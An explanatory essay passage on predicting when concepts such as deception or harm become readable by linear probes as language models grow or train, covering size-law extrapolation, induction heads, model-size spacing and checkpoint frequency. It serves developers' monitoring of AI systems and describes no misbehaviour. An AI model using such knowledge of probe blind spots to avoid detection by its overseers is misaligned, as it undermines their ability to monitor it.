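The more serious limitation is that the size law can only extend a decline in error that has already begun. If a concept is unreadable in every smaller model, its error is 0.5 at each size, the best-fitting slope is zero, and the law predicts an error of 0.5 for every larger model. Extrapolating this way from the two smallest Pythia models would have missed the jump in Ravulapalli and Chadha's binding test.

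The forecasts also only work if someone has already named the concept and collected labelled examples, so they give no warning about a concept that nobody thought to test.

### Can a theory forecast what measurements can't?

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on a mathematical theory of learning, compares the scaling laws of AI to the gas laws that early steam engineers used. Those laws showed that higher pressures and temperatures would make engines more efficient. The deeper theory needed to understand the accidents that came with high pressure, including a theory of phase transitions, arrived later. The talk argues that AI needs a similar theory. Wu and Wei's size law is a good example of the kind of regularity the talk describes, because it describes how error falls without explaining why it falls or where the fall begins.

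Induction heads are a small example of what an explanation can add. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never form them, so studying any number of one-layer models would have given no sign that they would appear in deeper ones. The reason is that to find what followed an earlier "Ada", a head must identify the token just after it, and in a single layer the head has no information about what preceded each token. A second layer solves this because a head in the first layer can copy each token's predecessor into that token's activation.

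Olsson and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation by altering the architecture so that each head could blend a token with the one before it when computing where to attend. One-layer models then showed the improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. Knowing the mechanism therefore made it possible to predict which models would have the ability, which extrapolating from one-layer models would not have done.

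No one has a comparable account of deception or harm. Theories of how truth directions form come closest, but the simple version of the mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues found in small models doesn't match what they saw in Pythia. For most concepts that matter to safety, developers still have to rely on measuring models at well-chosen sizes.

### A gradual onset can still fall between two models

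Whether an onset surprises a developer depends on how far apart the developer's models are, as well as on how steep the onset is. Suppose the AUROC of a probe for some concept depends on model size $N$, in billions of parameters, as

$$A(N) = 0.5 + 0.45\,\frac{N^{k}}{N^{k} + 20^{k}}, \qquad k = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17$$

This invented curve is smooth everywhere. It completes 10% of its rise by 10 billion parameters, half by 20 billion and 90% by 40 billion, so most of the onset takes a fourfold increase in size. That is slower than the binding onset in Pythia, which took at most a 2.7-fold increase in non-embedding parameters.

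Now compare a developer whose models grow tenfold each time with one whose models double.

| Model size (billions) | AUROC | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.500 | tenfold developer |
| 5 | 0.505 | doubling developer |
| 8 | 0.523 | tenfold developer |
| 10 | 0.545 | doubling developer |
| 20 | 0.725 | doubling developer |
| 40 | 0.905 | doubling developer |
| 80 | 0.945 | both |

To the developer who scales up tenfold, the onset looks like a jump from a model in which the concept is nearly unreadable to one in which it is almost fully readable. The developer who doubles model size sees the concept appear in the 20-billion-parameter model and can practise on two models before reaching the 80-billion one.

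A bigger test set gives earlier warning, but it can't replace results from the model sizes that were skipped. Scores of 0.523 and 0.545 would both be distinguishable from chance with 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative test examples, but not with 100 of each. With the larger set, the developer who scales up tenfold at a time would know at 8 billion parameters that the score had begun to rise, but not how far it would rise. Extending a power law through the errors of the two smaller models gives an error of 0.455 at 80 billion parameters, when the true error is 0.055.

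The power law would also mislead the developer who doubles model size each time, though less badly. Fitted to the models with 5, 10 and 20 billion parameters, it predicts an error of 0.22 at 40 billion, but the true error is 0.095. Still, this developer can see that the concept is quickly becoming readable and prepare for it.

The developer who scaled up tenfold was also unlucky. If each model is $g$ times as large as the last and we know nothing about where an onset lies, the chance that at least one model falls within a fourfold range of sizes is $\ln 4/\ln g$. For tenfold growth that is 60%, so the developer would skip the range 40% of the time. With fourfold growth or less, at least one model always falls inside it.

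Training a model of intermediate size would help. A 25-billion-parameter model is about halfway between 8 and 80 billion on a logarithmic scale. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the compute needed grows with the square of size, so this model would need about a tenth as much compute as the 80-billion one. Its AUROC in the example would be 0.80. The developer could test probes and steering on it before training the larger model.

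But new models seldom differ only in size. Merullo and colleagues found that, for factual relations, more training text can have an effect similar to that of more parameters. So a concept could appear in a new model no larger than the last, and a developer who tracks only parameter counts wouldn't expect it. Dropping a concept from the tests because earlier models lacked it is also a mistake, since its labelled examples would be needed as soon as a new model had it.

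### Between two checks in one training run

The same problem arises as a model trains on more tokens. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. On average, the model went from giving the 500th token at most about 1.2 times the probability it gave the 50th to giving it about 1.5 times.

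Olsson and colleagues had 200 evenly spaced training snapshots for small models. For the large ones, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had only 14 or 15, because they saved one each time the number of steps doubled. At most one of those can fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which they acknowledge makes the shape of the curves harder to judge.

But the timing was predictable, because the change came in about the same range of training tokens in models of very different sizes, as long as they had more than one layer. Someone who had followed a small model closely would have known when to inspect a large one.

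Whether regular checks can catch an abrupt change depends partly on how long the change takes. In the comments on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), a LessWrong forum post, one participant argued that most phase transitions happen over relatively few training steps. Another replied that all the known ones seem to span a fairly large share of training on a logarithmic axis, perhaps over 5%, but was unsure of the figure and doubted that these S-shaped curves are phase transitions in a stricter sense.

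Induction heads are consistent with both comments. According to Olsson and colleagues, they form in a window perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models, which implies a run of about 250 billion tokens. The window therefore takes up 1% of a linear axis. A logarithmic axis that starts at the first step, after about a million tokens, covers about 18 doublings of the token count. The window is one of those doublings, or about 5.6% of the axis.

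If the 5% figure held in general, it would be reassuring about late onsets but not about early ones. In a run of 250 billion tokens, 5% of the logarithmic axis corresponds to a 1.9-fold increase in training tokens. A developer who checked every 5 billion tokens would completely miss an onset that started at 1 billion, because it would end before 2 billion. An onset that started at 100 billion would last until about 186 billion, leaving time for 17 checks. Late onsets are probably more worrying, since the model is more capable by then, and evenly spaced checks are best at catching those. Checks at each doubling would fall within either onset at most once.

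The figure may be too optimistic, however. Baherwani and colleagues later found jumps between neighbouring checkpoints in small Pythia models. In a full Pythia run, 5% of the logarithmic axis is a 1.8-fold increase in training steps. Neighbouring checkpoints after step 2,000 are closer together than that, so even one jump between two of them would be a counterexample.

The second participant also expects the behaviours people care about most to involve a large fraction of a model's parameters. Models would then learn them either gradually or through a huge number of tiny transitions that average out. Linguistic probe scores rise steadily in the repeated Pythia runs, which fits this view, but there is no comparable evidence for deception or harm.

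A developer may also miss an onset unless they look for it. The formation of induction heads showed up as a bump in the overall training loss, but Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss averages over thousands of tokens, so a skill such as arithmetic would hardly affect it. A direction for one safety concept would probably be just as hard to notice. To find it, the developer would have to train and run a new probe for that concept at each check, because the direction may have moved. They would also need to test the model's behaviour, since whether a probe can read a concept doesn't reliably predict what the model does.

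If developers miss a concept's onset, they can recover more easily when it happened during a training run than when it happened between model sizes. A developer who kept earlier checkpoints can return to the last one without the concept, repeat that part of the training with more frequent checks, and test corrections as the concept forms. A developer who went straight from 8 to 80 billion parameters would first have to train a model of intermediate size, such as 20 billion.
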